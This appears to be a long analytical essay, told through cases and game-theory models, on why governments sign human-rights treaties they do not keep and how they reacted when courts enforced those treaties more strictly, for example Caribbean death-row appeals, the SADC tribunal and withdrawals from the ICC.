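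Vague wording can also help opposing sides reach agreement. After the Second World War, Italy's Christian Democrats wanted the new constitution to declare marriage indissoluble, which the left-wing parties opposed. Damele describes how the Communist leader Palmiro Togliatti and the Christian Democrat Aldo Moro settled on calling the family a "natural society", a phrase that each side could read in its own way. The final text did not mention indissolubility, and parliament was able to legalise divorce in 1970. The two sides might not have reached a compromise if they had needed to agree on what the phrase meant.

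### Words that bind later

The most ambitious claim for insincere promises is that they can turn into real ones. In *The socialization of international human rights norms into domestic practices*, Risse and Sikkink introduce a five-phase "spiral model" of how this happens. They tested it in eleven countries with Stephen Ropp and other colleagues.

1. Repression: a government abuses its people, and activists draw international attention to it.
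2. Denial: the government disputes the reports, or tells foreigners that its conduct is none of their business.
3. Tactical concessions: as the pressure continues, it gives something small, such as the release of a few well-known prisoners.
4. Prescriptive status: it writes the norm into law and stops disputing that the norm is valid, although abuses may continue.
5. Rule-consistent behaviour: officials comply as a matter of routine.

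Rulers act mostly from calculation in the early phases. Argument and persuasion matter more later, and institutions and habit complete the change. A concession made in bad faith may therefore still have consequences. Indonesia set up a National Commission on Human Rights in 1993, under Suharto. Risse and Sikkink credit it with a low-key but positive record of documenting abuses and recommending policy changes.

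This sequence depends on rulers misjudging the consequences of what they say. Suharto presumably allowed the commission because he expected it to be harmless. If the spiral model is right, a strict enforcer could prevent some reforms that now happen slowly, because a ruler who knew that a concession would bind him at once would have less reason to make it. Risse and Sikkink also treat sustained pressure from activist networks, at home and abroad, as necessary for lasting change, so someone would still need to keep pressing the ruler after he made a concession.

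The evidence that states generally move through all five phases is not strong. Guatemala's security forces killed more than 100,000 people between 1966 and 1986, and by 1997 forensic teams were digging up mass graves. It is hard to say how much the country's earlier promises contributed to this apparent success, because the civil war had also ended in December 1996. In Kenya and Tunisia, conditions stopped improving or grew worse. Rousseau (2018) notes that later research challenged the model, and Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui found no clear benefit from ratification in repressive states. The sequence seems possible under favourable conditions, but a government that ratifies in bad faith has not necessarily started it.

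### Who pays for the gap

Nielsen and Simmons found little sign that ratifying a treaty protects a government from pressure to change. Critics of the gap often argue that it does, as Hathaway did, and this would be a serious objection if it were generally true. Empty promises may still mislead people who know nothing else about a country.

The objection on behalf of victims is harder to answer. Krasner describes conventions as leaving at least one party better off and none worse off. The parties he counts are rulers, so the calculation leaves out a woman whom the police torture while her government makes tactical concessions. Defenders of the gap can reply that the police would have tortured her without a treaty too. That reply is good if the alternative was no treaty, but weak if governments would have agreed to a shorter treaty and kept it, because then the more ambitious treaty leaves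 her worse off.

Applying a norm selectively does a different kind of harm. Farrell's *More on US hypocrisy* (2014) cites a senior American official who told the *Washington Post* that countries helping against terrorism got a "free pass" on human rights, while Washington tried to "ream" less helpful ones. A government under criticism can use such treatment to argue that the norm is only a weapon. This also undermines sincere appeals to the norm. By Elster's reasoning, insincere appeals to a principle work only while enough people take it seriously, and each obvious double standard gives them a reason to stop.

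Mark Carney (2026), the prime minister of Canada, made a related complaint in *The Old Order is Not Coming Back*, a speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. He said that countries like his had always known that the story of a rules-based international order was "partially false". The strongest states exempted themselves when it suited them, and international law was applied more or less rigorously depending on who was accused or who the victim was. But the fiction was useful, he added, because American power helped to provide open sea lanes, stable finance and collective security, so Canada praised the rules and mostly avoided mentioning the exceptions.

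Carney compared this to a story Havel told as a dissident, about a greengrocer who puts a communist slogan in his shop window. Neither the greengrocer nor anyone else believes the slogan, but the system lasts as long as every shopkeeper displays it. Carney urged countries and companies to take their signs down. He said this means applying the same standards to allies and rivals, and building institutions that work as described.

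He complained that the fiction had stopped being useful because great powers had begun to use tariffs, finance and supply chains to coerce the countries that depended on them. He did not argue that it had been wrong from the start, or promise to end selectivity. In the same speech he announced new partnerships with China and Qatar and acknowledged that not every partner shares Canada's values.

Havel's own career also complicates the comparison. In 1977 he helped launch Charter 77, a declaration in which Czechoslovak dissidents asked their government to respect the two UN human rights covenants it had ratified. Unlike the greengrocer's slogan, the covenants gave people a claim against the state, however insincerely the government had joined them. The authorities jailed several signatories, including Havel, and communist rule lasted another twelve years. Still, the dissidents would have lost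 that claim if the government had withdrawn from the covenants.

### What the leaks did

Farrell and Finnemore wrote their 2013 essay after two large leaks. Chelsea Manning, an American soldier, had passed hundreds of thousands of classified diplomatic cables to WikiLeaks, and Edward Snowden, who had worked for the National Security Agency, had revealed how widely the agency spied. The essay argued that little of this surprised experts. Other governments had known or suspected much of it but said nothing, because they benefited from American power and feared retaliation. Once the documents were public, those governments could no longer pretend not to know.

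In a post for the political science site Good Authority, Farrell gave Brazil as an example. President Dilma Rousseff probably suspected that the United States was spying on her government, but she wanted closer economic ties. After the leaks, she cancelled a state visit to Washington and made an angry speech at the United Nations because doing nothing would have hurt her party's chances of re-election.

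The essay predicted a "hypocrisy collapse", in which the United States would have much less room to depart from its stated ideals. It could admit that it acted from self-interest, which would be easy but might undo the cooperation it had built, or it could behave more as it claimed to, which the two scholars recommended. The first commenter on Farrell's post suggested that Washington might start preaching what it practised instead, and Farrell conceded that the essay sounded more hopeful than he probably was.

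Michael Cohen, a fellow at the Century Foundation, an American think tank, replied that the leaks would have no lasting diplomatic effect. He thought the cables showed American officials saying much the same in private as in public. More tellingly, he pointed out that the invasion of Iraq and the use of torture after 2001 had exposed a far wider gap, and no ally had left. He quoted Robert Gates, a former defence secretary, as saying that "governments deal with the United States because it's in their interest". In the discussion of this exchange, Farrell gave a testable version of his forecast. He wrote that leaders such as Angela Merkel would want to return to business as usual, but angry publics in at least some countries would stop them.

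Events mostly favoured Cohen on diplomacy. The 2013 essay claimed that Washington had been forced to give up its campaign to shame China over hacking, but in May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking. The essay also predicted that other countries would reject the American distinction between spying for security and stealing trade secrets. President Xi Jinping accepted it, at least on paper, in a September 2015 agreement with President Obama. Rousseff had made her visit to Washington that June.

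Farrell and Finnemore's predictions were more accurate on privacy. They had predicted a transatlantic fight over personal data, and the European Union's highest court struck down the main arrangement for sending such data to American companies in 2015, then its replacement in 2020, largely because of American surveillance. Both rulings grew out of complaints by an Austrian campaigner, Max Schrems, so the pressure came more through the courts than from angry voters. Congress also ended the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015, which clearly brought American conduct closer to American rhetoric.

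American hypocrisy did eventually lose much of its usefulness, but mainly for reasons other than leaks. In their later piece, Farrell and Finnemore put much of the blame on President Trump's lack of interest in any ideals beyond "crude nationalism". Carney blamed economic coercion and did not mention leaks. A government can close the gap by lowering its professed standards, as that first reader expected, even if nobody has exposed the gap. The episode is only a partial guide to what an enforcer would do, because after a leak other governments can go back to ignoring the hypocrisy once the anger fades.

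### Hide, restrict or relax

The economist Robin Hanson predicts a similar collision in private life in *A Coming Hypocralypse?*, published on Overcoming Bias. Companies are developing technology that reads people's feelings from their faces, voices, gaze and gait, often without their consent. People also support many rules because they like how their support makes them look, and such rules adapt slowly. Hanson expects trouble when machines can show that many people have the attractions, prejudices or contempt that these rules condemn. He says he does not know whether people will then cover themselves up, restrict the technology or relax the rules.

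States could try all of these. Hiding works for some breaches. An interior ministry can keep journalists out of a prison and prosecute officials who talk, so it has more control over what outsiders see than most people have over their facial expressions. Hiding works badly for discriminatory laws, because a registrar who refuses a mother's application needs a written rule to apply. Hiding would fail altogether against an AI enforcer unless states had limited what it could observe.

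States can more realistically restrict an observer than individuals can. Hanson doubts that regulation will do much about devices that anyone can carry, but governments already limit what their monitors can see by withholding the dues that pay for the Committee's meetings, refusing visits and declining the inquiry procedure under the Optional Protocol. Since an AI enforcer would get its authority from states, they could refuse to grant it, or keep prisons and family courts outside its reach. They would have to set these limits at the start, because they might not be able to impose new ones later on an enforcer that nobody can wear down.

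States write the rules, so they can also relax them. The obstacle, as Hanson describes it, is that nobody wants to be seen proposing a lower standard. Few governments would want to sponsor a convention that banned only some forms of discrimination against women. But reservations show that governments will state an unpopular position when they think a duty might constrain them, and they could replace tacit gaps between promise and conduct with written exceptions.

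Hanson's post gives little attention to compliance, since people cannot simply decide to feel differently. Governments have more choice. A parliament can give mothers equal nationality rights in a single vote, but ending police violence takes years even for a government that wants to do it. Exposure might therefore lead governments to reform nationality law quickly and to seek exemptions where reform is slow or expensive.

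Hanson expects the technology to be weak at first and to flag only the worst offenders, so people will approve of strict rules and set precedents before it begins to flag everyone else. The same could happen with states. European governments might welcome strict detection with the Taliban in mind, then find some years later that it was recording the pay gaps in their own ministries.

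## What does certain enforcement do to the bargaining over a treaty?

If governments had expected an enforcer to act on every breach of CEDAW, they would have had to weigh the burden of complying before they joined, and that might have changed who joined.

Suppose that joining a treaty brings a state a benefit b, such as approval at home or access to a market. After joining, the state can comply and bear a burden c, or break the treaty and face an expected penalty of p × s, where p is the chance of punishment and s is the size of the penalty. It will choose the option that burdens it less, so it joins if b is at least the smaller of c and p × s.

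In this invented example, ten states would lose 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10 and 12 respectively by complying. Joining is worth 3.5 to each of them, and the penalty is 25.

| Situation | States that join | States that comply |
|---|---|---|
| Weak enforcement (p = 0.1) | 10 | 3 |
| Certain enforcement (p = 1) | 4 | 4 |
| Certain enforcement, with the treaty's demands and costs halved | 7 | 7 |
| Certain enforcement of the full treaty, with b raised to 13 | 10 | 10 |

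Under weak enforcement, the expected penalty is 2.5. That is less than the 3.5 a state gains by joining, so every state benefits from joining even if it breaks the treaty, and only the three with compliance costs of 0, 1 and 2 do better by complying. Under certain enforcement, the expected penalty is 25, which no state would choose to incur. Joining then means complying, which is worthwhile only for the four states with costs of 3 or less. The treaty loses six members, all of which were breaking it, and the state with a cost of 3 now complies, so the number of complying states rises from three to four.

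All ten states stay as long as the expected penalty is no more than 3.5, which it reaches when p is 0.14. By then four states already comply. If p rises any further, the other six leave at once and compliance doesn't increase, because no state will accept a burden greater than 3.5 to belong. Real states differ in what they gain and what they fear, so they would leave at different points. But a voluntary treaty still cannot get a state to accept a compliance burden greater than membership is worth to it.

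Halving the demands brings in three more states. If cost is a rough measure of how much a state has to change, the four members of the full treaty change by 6 units in total, and the seven members of the halved treaty change by 10.5. But the original four now change only half as much, so women in those countries gain less than they would under the full treaty, while women in the three new member states gain more.

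In the last row, all ten states accept the full treaty because joining is worth more to them. The outcome depends heavily on b, and enforcement might change b. In an arms treaty, each state benefits when its rivals comply, so certain enforcement could raise b a great deal. The effect is less obvious for a human rights treaty, but membership might become better evidence of good conduct. With p at 0.1, only three members in ten comply, so a donor learns little from a ratification, which may be one reason Nielsen and Simmons found so few rewards for it. If every member complied, donors might take more notice of ratification, provided they cared enough about the treaty to reward anyone.

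### Easy treaties and demanding ones

When enforcement is certain, every member complies with both the full treaty and the halved one, so the rate of compliance doesn't show how much either achieves. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, compare this to a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music funding did any harm. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 per cent less, and at fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The counts are equally low, so she decides that rehearsals make no difference, but the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces.

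Governments can also choose treaties that are easy to comply with. Downs and his colleagues define a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They argue that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement.

They were replying to what they call the managerial school, whose best-known members are the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes. Writing in 1993, the Chayeses found it inconceivable that governments would work so hard to negotiate treaties that they did not expect to constrain them. In their view, states usually comply, and most breaches result from ambiguous wording, a lack of money or skill, or social and economic changes beyond governments' control. They recommend better ways of settling disputes, practical help, and openness about what each state is doing. They distrust punishment because it is expensive and because only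 powerful states can impose it alone. An enforcer that treated strong and weak states alike would answer part of that objection.

Downs and colleagues illustrate their argument with two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without an agreement. Both gain from lower tariffs, but each can gain more for a while by raising its own again. The only penalty is that the other country then stops cooperating for a time. With the values Downs and colleagues chose, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent survives if this punishment lasts two periods. Deeper cuts increase the temptation to cheat faster than they increase the benefit of the treaty, so the punishment must last longer. Even a permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. To go deeper, the countries would need a penalty worse than losing the treaty, which an outside enforcer might supply.

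Their best practical example is oil pollution. From 1954 to 1978, international limits on the oil that tankers could discharge at sea had little effect. A new agreement in 1978 required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and ports could turn away or detain a ship that lacked the right certificate. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, and compliance became almost perfect. But detection improved along with the penalty, because an inspector in port can see whether a ship has the tanks but not what it discharged a week earlier.

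In trade, governments strengthened enforcement when they made deeper commitments. Before the World Trade Organization replaced the earlier system in 1995, either side in a dispute could veto a panel's ruling. Under the new rules, a ruling stood unless every member agreed to reject it. In December 2019 the organisation's appeals body stopped hearing cases because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. A government could not escape enforcement this way if nobody could weaken the enforcer.

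The argument is less convincing for arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles, and later treaties cut conventional forces in Europe and strategic weapons. These were deep agreements without enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues are reluctant to count them because the Soviet system was collapsing, but the 1987 agreement came two years before the Berlin Wall fell.

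They also explain why governments might want some slack in a treaty they support. A leader who favours free trade knows that a recession may make it tempting to protect an industry. Governments therefore set penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to let them cheat when they badly need to. In the joining rule, this means they deliberately choose a low p × s. A government that sincerely supports CEDAW may want similar slack in case of a budget crisis or a difficult coalition partner.

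The managerial school explains some breaches of CEDAW better than others. A poor state may want to open shelters for abused women but lack the money, and funding would then help more than a penalty. But administrative failure hardly explains a nationality law that favours fathers. The school's starting assumption, that states mostly keep their treaties, also doesn't fit the record on torture.

### Holding out for better terms

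Governments that expect a treaty to bind them also have more reason to fight over its terms. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) divides cooperation between two states into two phases.

1. Bargaining: the states must choose between two deals. Both would rather have either deal than none, but they disagree about which is better. Each holds out, at a cost, until one gives in and accepts the deal the other prefers. Game theorists call this a war of attrition.
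2. Enforcement: the states carry out the deal as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each can gain in the short run by cheating while the other cooperates, but once the other notices, cooperation ends and both are worse off.

Enforcement, the second phase, works if the states care about the future, gain little by cheating, and detect cheating quickly. If they could detect and respond to cheating instantly, it would bring no short-term gain, and the enforcement problem would disappear. An AI enforcer would come close to this, but the states would still face the bargaining problem of the first phase.

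How states expect enforcement to go affects how they bargain. If two states think no deal will hold, either one loses nothing by conceding better terms to the other and ignoring them later, so neither has a reason to bargain seriously. Fearon predicts that such states will talk about how to make monitoring possible, "commit" to vague agreements for political purposes, or not bargain at all. In the 1950s, when the Soviet Union refused to let inspectors in, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles used arms talks more to win over public opinion than to reach an agreement. The quick agreement on CEDAW's text may be another example, although many governments presumably also agreed with the text.

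If the states do expect a deal to hold, they may hold out for a long time. In Fearon's model, if neither gives in at once, the expected delay in years is

(x − y) ÷ [r × (1 + k₁ + k₂ − (x − y))]

Here x is what the first state gains each year from the deal it prefers, and y is what it gains from the other deal, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The second state gains 1 − x and 1 − y from the same deals. Each year without a deal, the first state loses k₁ and the second loses k₂. Both discount the future at rate r.

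In one of Fearon's examples, x is 1, y is 0, each state loses 5 a year without a deal, and r is 10 per cent. The expected delay is one year, and the states have about a 63 per cent chance of settling within that time. If r falls to 1 per cent, the formula gives an expected delay of ten years. States that discount the future less have more to gain from the better deal and lose less by waiting another year for it.

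Trade talks seem to work like this. In the Kennedy Round, negotiators made the concessions that settled it in May 1967, just before the American delegation's authority to negotiate ran out. Two rounds later, in the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let several such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Fearon acknowledges that talks also drag on because the subject is complicated or governments need time to win support at home. He could measure states' concern for the future only roughly.

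A larger weakness is that the model allows only two deals, while real negotiators can usually compromise between them. If states could offer any compromise and knew each other's limits, they would normally settle at once. If they were unsure of those limits, they might still hold out to show that they could wait. Fearon concludes that bargaining theory gives no clear answer for such cases.

### Terms that nobody can change later

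The incentive to hold out would be greatest if an enforcer applied a treaty's terms forever. Since CEDAW has no withdrawal clause, a badly drafted article would then bind every later government.

Suppose a better version of a clause is worth 1 unit a year to a state that discounts the future at 3 per cent annually. Ten years of the better clause are worth about 8.6 units, and a permanent one is worth about 33, nearly four times as much. For a state that discounts at 1 per cent, the figures are about 9.5 and 100. If enforcement were certain, a government that accepted "all appropriate measures" in 1979 because the phrase seemed harmless would have good reason to spend years arguing about what it covers.

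Permanent terms would also make governments more cautious about joining at all, because being able to break a treaty limits how much it can cost them. Suppose a state in the invented example thinks compliance will probably cost 3 but has a 10 per cent chance of costing 12. The average cost is 3.9, more than the 3.5 the state gains by joining, so it stays out if enforcement is certain. Under weak enforcement it can join safely, because it can break the treaty and face an expected penalty of 2.5. Nobody can predict what equality between women and men will require in fifty years, so some states that sincerely support it might also be cautious about joining.

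Politicians may not look that far ahead. Fearon lists elections and unstable governments among the reasons why states discount the future, and a leader who expects to lose office next year has little reason to argue over a clause that will constrain someone else. If so, permanent enforcement would not delay agreement much, but it would commit later governments to terms that nobody had examined carefully. Pinochet ratified the torture convention days before the vote that ended his rule, which suggests that some governments would take this risk.

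### Do deeper treaties have fewer members?

In 1996, Downs and colleagues said they did not know whether governments have to choose between a deep treaty and a large membership. Most of the later evidence comes from environmental treaties, because there are hundreds of them and many are open to every state.

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, counted the ratifications that 211 such treaties had received by 2006. They allowed for each treaty's subject and how long it had been open. Treaties with specific numerical targets had about 30 per cent fewer ratifications. Provisions for monitoring or enforcement made no clear difference, and treaties with procedures for settling disputes had 29 per cent more ratifications. Treaties that offered help to developing countries had more than seven times as many as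 those that did not. An effect that large may partly reflect other differences between treaties that come with aid and those that don't, but it fits the joining rule, since aid lowers the cost of complying and makes membership more valuable.

The study concludes that governments do not necessarily need to weaken a treaty to attract members. Two of its researchers, Spilker and Koubi, later reached a less hopeful result. Their 2016 paper, *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles*, followed about 160 countries and 220 environmental treaties from 1950 to 2000. It called a treaty "hard" if it had at least two of three features: numerical targets, monitoring and enforcement, and a procedure for settling disputes. The odds that a given country would ratify a hard treaty in a given year were almost 24 per cent lower than for other treaties.

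The two results conflict less than they seem to. The second study combines features that had different effects in the first, although Spilker and Koubi found much the same when they required only one feature or all three. The second study also measures the chance of ratifying each year, whereas the first counts total ratifications at the end. A lower yearly chance may mean that states join a hard treaty later, rather than that fewer ever join.

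Neither study can show what certain enforcement would do. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that most of the enforcement provisions they counted may exist only on paper. In the invented example, the treaty loses no members when p rises from 0.02 to 0.1, and six leave only after p passes 0.14. A study of treaties with weak enforcement could therefore find no loss of members even if strict enforcement would drive many away. The finding on numerical targets may be a better guide, because a target makes it obvious when a state has failed to meet it. Mulesky and colleagues found a similar reluctance to ratify human rights treaties with more demanding obligations.

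A deeper treaty may also lose fewer members if states don't all have to meet the same standard. Bernauer and colleagues cite a 2004 model by Michael Gilligan in which the trade-off between depth and membership exists only when every member must adopt the same level of policy. CEDAW's reservations let states choose different levels, but some have chosen a level close to zero.

### Treaties without reciprocal gains

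The models describe treaties whose members want something from one another. Downs and colleagues' tariff example and Fearon's second phase both depend on the threat of answering a breach in kind, and that threat does not work for human rights.

Spilker and Koubi expect their findings to apply to human rights treaties for a related reason. Countries can't sensibly answer pollution with more pollution either, so provisions for monitoring and enforcement matter more to a state that is deciding whether to ratify. The comparison is only partly right, because a state that cuts its emissions benefits when others cut theirs and so has a reason to want the treaty enforced against them, which parties to CEDAW seldom have.

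Downs and colleagues limited their argument to treaties that reduce something harmful to all the members, such as tariffs, weapons or pollution. They assumed that states will rarely put much effort into negotiating agreements that they will continually violate. But governments have written demanding human rights treaties and then broken them in large numbers. For these treaties, the risk that a strict enforcer would push governments to write undemanding terms is therefore a bigger concern than the risk that good compliance hides undemanding terms.

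Fearon's model also assumes that the states holding out lose something from the delay. Suppose two deals differ by 0.5 and r is 10 per cent. If each state loses 5 a year without a deal, the expected delay is about six months. If they lose almost nothing, it is about ten years. Governments negotiating an enforceable convention on women's equality would be closer to the second case, because the lack of a treaty would mostly harm women who were not part of the negotiations.

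## What have governments done when rights were enforced more strictly than they expected?

Some governments have faced a rise in enforcement like the one in the invented example, but after they had joined, when a court or prosecutor began to enforce a commitment that had previously required little of them. They responded by leaving, attacking the court, seeking narrower terms, making a token change, or complying, and several tried more than one of these.

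These cases are the closest real evidence of how governments respond when they lose leeway they expected to have, but they show only whether governments stay in a treaty. Staying is easier than joining, because a member would have to leave publicly, while a non-member can simply stay out. A government that stays under stricter enforcement might still have refused to join on those terms.

### Death row in the Caribbean

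Jamaica accepted the complaints procedure of the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1975, and Trinidad and Tobago did so in 1980. This let prisoners complain to the UN Human Rights Committee, and they could also complain to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. Both bodies could only recommend a remedy, and neither the Covenant nor the American Convention on Human Rights banned the death penalty outright. The two countries had kept the Privy Council, a panel of British judges in London, as their highest court after independence. In 1982 the Privy Council rejected the argument that a long wait for execution was itself inhuman.

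In January 1979, a Jamaican court convicted Earl Pratt and Ivan Morgan of murder and sentenced them to death. The Court of Appeal upheld their sentences in 1980 but took almost four more years to give its reasons. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights and the UN Human Rights Committee both recommended sparing the men, but Jamaica continued to consider hanging them. In November 1993, the Privy Council reversed its earlier position and held that executing them after fourteen years on death row would be inhuman punishment under Jamaica's constitution. It added that a delay of more than five years would normally require the sentence to be reduced to life in prison. The five-year limit allowed about two years for domestic appeals and eighteen months for a complaint to the Human Rights Committee.

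Helfer (2002) explains in *Overlegalizing Human Rights* why this timetable could not work. The Committee took an average of 44 to 56 months over complaints filed between 1989 and 1993, and a prisoner could go to the Commission first and the Committee afterwards. Neither body's decisions were binding, but if a government waited for both, the five years ran out and it had to commute the sentence, even if neither found a violation.

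Governments complied with the ruling at first. Jamaica commuted 105 death sentences, Trinidad and Tobago 53, and Barbados 9. But prisoners filed 149 international complaints from 1994 to 1999, up from 51 in the previous five years, and British law firms handled four-fifths of the new ones. In July 1994 Trinidad and Tobago hanged Glen Ashby days before his five years were up, although the Human Rights Committee had asked it to wait. The Committee discussed his case in public. Its *Summary Record of the 1352nd Meeting* (1994) notes that the Committee had received well over 100 death penalty cases in eight years.

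The governments then asked the Privy Council to extend the five-year limit or to exclude the time taken by international complaints. Barbados threatened to quit the complaints procedure, but the judges refused the request. In 1997 Jamaica and Trinidad and Tobago tried to limit each international body to seven months to decide a case, and both bodies refused.

Jamaica left the covenant's complaints procedure in October 1997 but stayed under the Inter-American Commission, and its death row prisoners then sent their complaints there. Trinidad and Tobago gave notice in May 1998 that it was leaving both the complaints procedure and the American Convention on Human Rights. Its withdrawal from the complaints procedure took effect in August, and it rejoined at once with a reservation barring complaints from death row prisoners about their trial, detention, sentence or execution. *Trinidad and Tobago*,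 a compilation of treaty records, reproduces Germany's objection that leaving and rejoining in this way might set a bad precedent.

Guyana did the same in January 1999, after the Committee recommended that it release two condemned men. The Privy Council had not heard appeals from Guyana since 1970, so the five-year rule cannot explain the decision. In a statement held in the Dutch government's treaty database, Guyana stressed that the reservation did not reduce its duties under the covenant itself. It kept those commitments formally but tried to stop the Committee from reviewing its compliance with some of them.

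### Kennedy and what followed

Rawle Kennedy, who was sentenced to death in 1993 after a retrial, complained to the Human Rights Committee in December 1998 and challenged Trinidad and Tobago's reservation. In *Communication No 845/1999* (1999), the Committee agreed to hear him. It found the reservation incompatible with the purpose of the complaints procedure, because the reservation gave one group of prisoners less protection than everyone else, and severed it. Four members dissented. They pointed out that a state need not accept complaints at all, and argued that severance cannot apply when a state has plainly made its reservation a condition of joining.

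In March 2000 the government confirmed the dissenters' reading of its intentions by giving notice that it was leaving the procedure altogether. By the time the Committee issued its final views in *Communication No. 845/1998* (2002), Trinidad and Tobago had been out for almost two years. The Committee had tried to protect condemned prisoners, but everyone in the country lost the right to bring it new complaints on any subject, as Jamaicans already had.

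Leaving did little to bring back hanging. Both countries kept the Privy Council, so the five-year rule still applied. Trinidad and Tobago hanged ten men in 1999, some of them in defiance of orders from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, but executed no one for at least the next 25 years. Jamaica, which had last hanged a prisoner in 1988, did not resume executions. In 2001 Caribbean governments agreed to create their own court to replace the Privy Council, and many campaigners feared that it would allow executions to go ahead. But in 2006 the new court upheld the commutation of two death sentences in Barbados, partly because the men could expect the state to wait for their international complaints to be decided.

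### Two ways to lose slack

Helfer calls this "overlegalization". After a state ratifies a treaty, the treaty's rules may become more binding or more precise, or outsiders may gain more power to apply them. The treaty is overlegalized if it then requires more change from the state than it did at ratification and so creates opposition at home or pressure to leave.

Helfer describes two ways a treaty can bind a government more strictly than it expected. In the first, the commitment itself grows, as when judges read a new duty into an old clause. In the second, the commitment stays the same, but outsiders become better at detecting or remedying breaches. The second is lost slack in the sense used here. Helfer thinks a government can hardly justify objecting to enforcement of what it freely accepted, but he expects that it might leave the treaty anyway. He also raises the unsettling possibility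 that the best level of compliance for some states is less than perfect.

The Caribbean case belongs mostly to the first form. The governments could fairly say that the meaning of "inhuman punishment" had changed between 1982 and 1993, so their reaction is weaker evidence about enforcement alone. Helfer considers two other explanations. One is strong feeling about hanging, which 87 per cent of adult Jamaicans supported in a 1999 poll, and the other is resentment of judges in London. Resentment explains less, because the governments tried to persuade the Privy Council before they moved to replace it.

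Only five of the region's twelve Commonwealth states had accepted the covenant's complaints procedure, and three of those five withdrew from it, though Guyana rejoined immediately. Barbados never carried out its threat.

### Closing a court in southern Africa

The members of the Southern African Development Community, a regional bloc, promised in their founding treaty of 1992 to respect human rights and the rule of law. The bloc's tribunal, which began work in Namibia in 2005, let individuals enforce that general promise. Mike Campbell, a white Zimbabwean farmer, took his case there after Zimbabwe changed its constitution to stop landowners from going to court over the seizure of their farms. Another 77 farmers joined him. In November 2008 the tribunal ruled that Zimbabwe had denied them a hearing and discriminated against them by race, and that it owed them compensation.

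Zimbabwe ignored the ruling and argued that the tribunal had no lawful authority over it. The judges reported this to the bloc's heads of government, who could have punished Zimbabwe but instead suspended the tribunal in August 2010. A review they had commissioned found that the tribunal was lawful, but they never reopened it, and in 2014 they adopted a new protocol under which only states could bring cases. South Africa's Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that President Jacob Zuma had acted unlawfully by taking part in these decisions, and South Africa withdrew its signature from the protocol.

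The farmers got little from their victory. Campbell died in 2011, and in 2020 Zimbabwe agreed to pay $3.5 billion for buildings and other improvements but not for the land. People elsewhere in the region also lost a court, though most had no connection to the dispute. No government had to leave the treaty, because the members jointly controlled the judges' appointments and jurisdiction.

Governments that try to limit a court's powers sometimes fail. In 2009 Gambia tried to narrow the powers of West Africa's regional court after losing a case there over a missing journalist, but the other member states refused.

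### Leaving the International Criminal Court

Burundi left the International Criminal Court in October 2017, eighteen months after the prosecutor began examining political killings there. The Philippines gave notice that it would leave in March 2018, a month after the prosecutor began examining thousands of killings in President Rodrigo Duterte's "war on drugs". Unlike the Caribbean governments, both were reacting to the enforcement of rules whose meaning had not changed.

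Both governments remained within the court's reach after leaving. A withdrawal takes effect a year after notice, and the court keeps jurisdiction over crimes committed while the state was a member. Judges approved an investigation of Burundi two days before its exit took effect. In March 2025 Philippine police arrested Duterte, by then out of office, and flew him to The Hague. His successor had fallen out with the Duterte family, so the arrest depended as much on Philippine politics as on the court's rules.

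In September 2025 the military governments of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced that they were leaving the International Criminal Court immediately and called it a tool of neocolonial repression. The court's statute does not allow an immediate exit. Mali had asked for an investigation in 2012, when rebels held the north of the country. Venezuela, which the prosecutor had been investigating since 2021, also moved to withdraw, saying the court was geographically biased, according to Euronews' *Venezuela kilép a Nemzetközi Büntetőbíróságból* (2026).

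Hungary moved to leave the International Criminal Court in a dispute over Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, whom it had a duty to arrest. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán announced the withdrawal in April 2025 while hosting Netanyahu, and parliament approved it by 134 votes to 37, as VietNamNet's *Hungary không rút khỏi ICC* reports. Because withdrawal required a year's notice, it was not due to take effect until 2 June 2026. Orbán's successor, Péter Magyar, reversed the decision that May, according to The Brussels Times' *Prime Minister Magyar stops Hungary's withdrawal from the ICC*.

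The United States, which never joined the court, has announced sanctions against it. In October 2026, the other G7 countries, along with Denmark and the Netherlands, rejected the sanctions in a joint statement. Magyar Hírlap's *Trump ellen fordultak a G7 országok* (2026) also reports that the sanctions could still seriously hinder the court's work.

### Leaving a treaty that nobody enforced strictly

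The Istanbul Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on violence against women, has expert monitors but no court of its own. Turkey was the first state to ratify it, in 2012, and left by presidential decree in July 2021. The government claimed that people who wanted to "normalise homosexuality" had hijacked the convention. Turkey kept its own law on protecting women from violence, but women's groups lost the outside monitors and a standard they could cite.

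Latvia joined the Istanbul Convention in 2024, and its parliament voted 56 to 32 to leave in October 2025. Supporters of withdrawal objected to what they called gender ideology. President Edgars Rinkēvičs sent the law back to parliament, arguing that joining and leaving within one parliamentary term would make allies doubt Latvia's good faith. At least 10,000 people protested in Riga, according to Euronews' *Protesto em massa contra a potencial saída da Letónia* (2025). Parliament then voted 53 to 18 to accept proposals on the law until 1 November 2026, according to bb.lv's *Сейм берет паузу* (2025). This left the decision to the parliament elected in October 2026.

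Latvia was still a party to the Istanbul Convention when its new parliament approved a government on 17 November 2026. The two governing parties hold 51 of the 100 seats, and Xinhua's *Latvian parliament approves new coalition gov't* (2026) lists the government's priorities as the economy, public savings, defence and administration. The National Alliance supports the convention's measures against violence but rejects its definition of gender, according to Daily Baltic's *Latvia's next parliament to revisit Istanbul Convention dispute* (2026). Prime Minister Andris Kulbergs, whose United List is the other governing party, has suggested a consultative referendum. That would require a constitutional amendment, according to Daily Baltic's *Next Saeima may shelve convention debate* (2026), so the question may stay open for some time.

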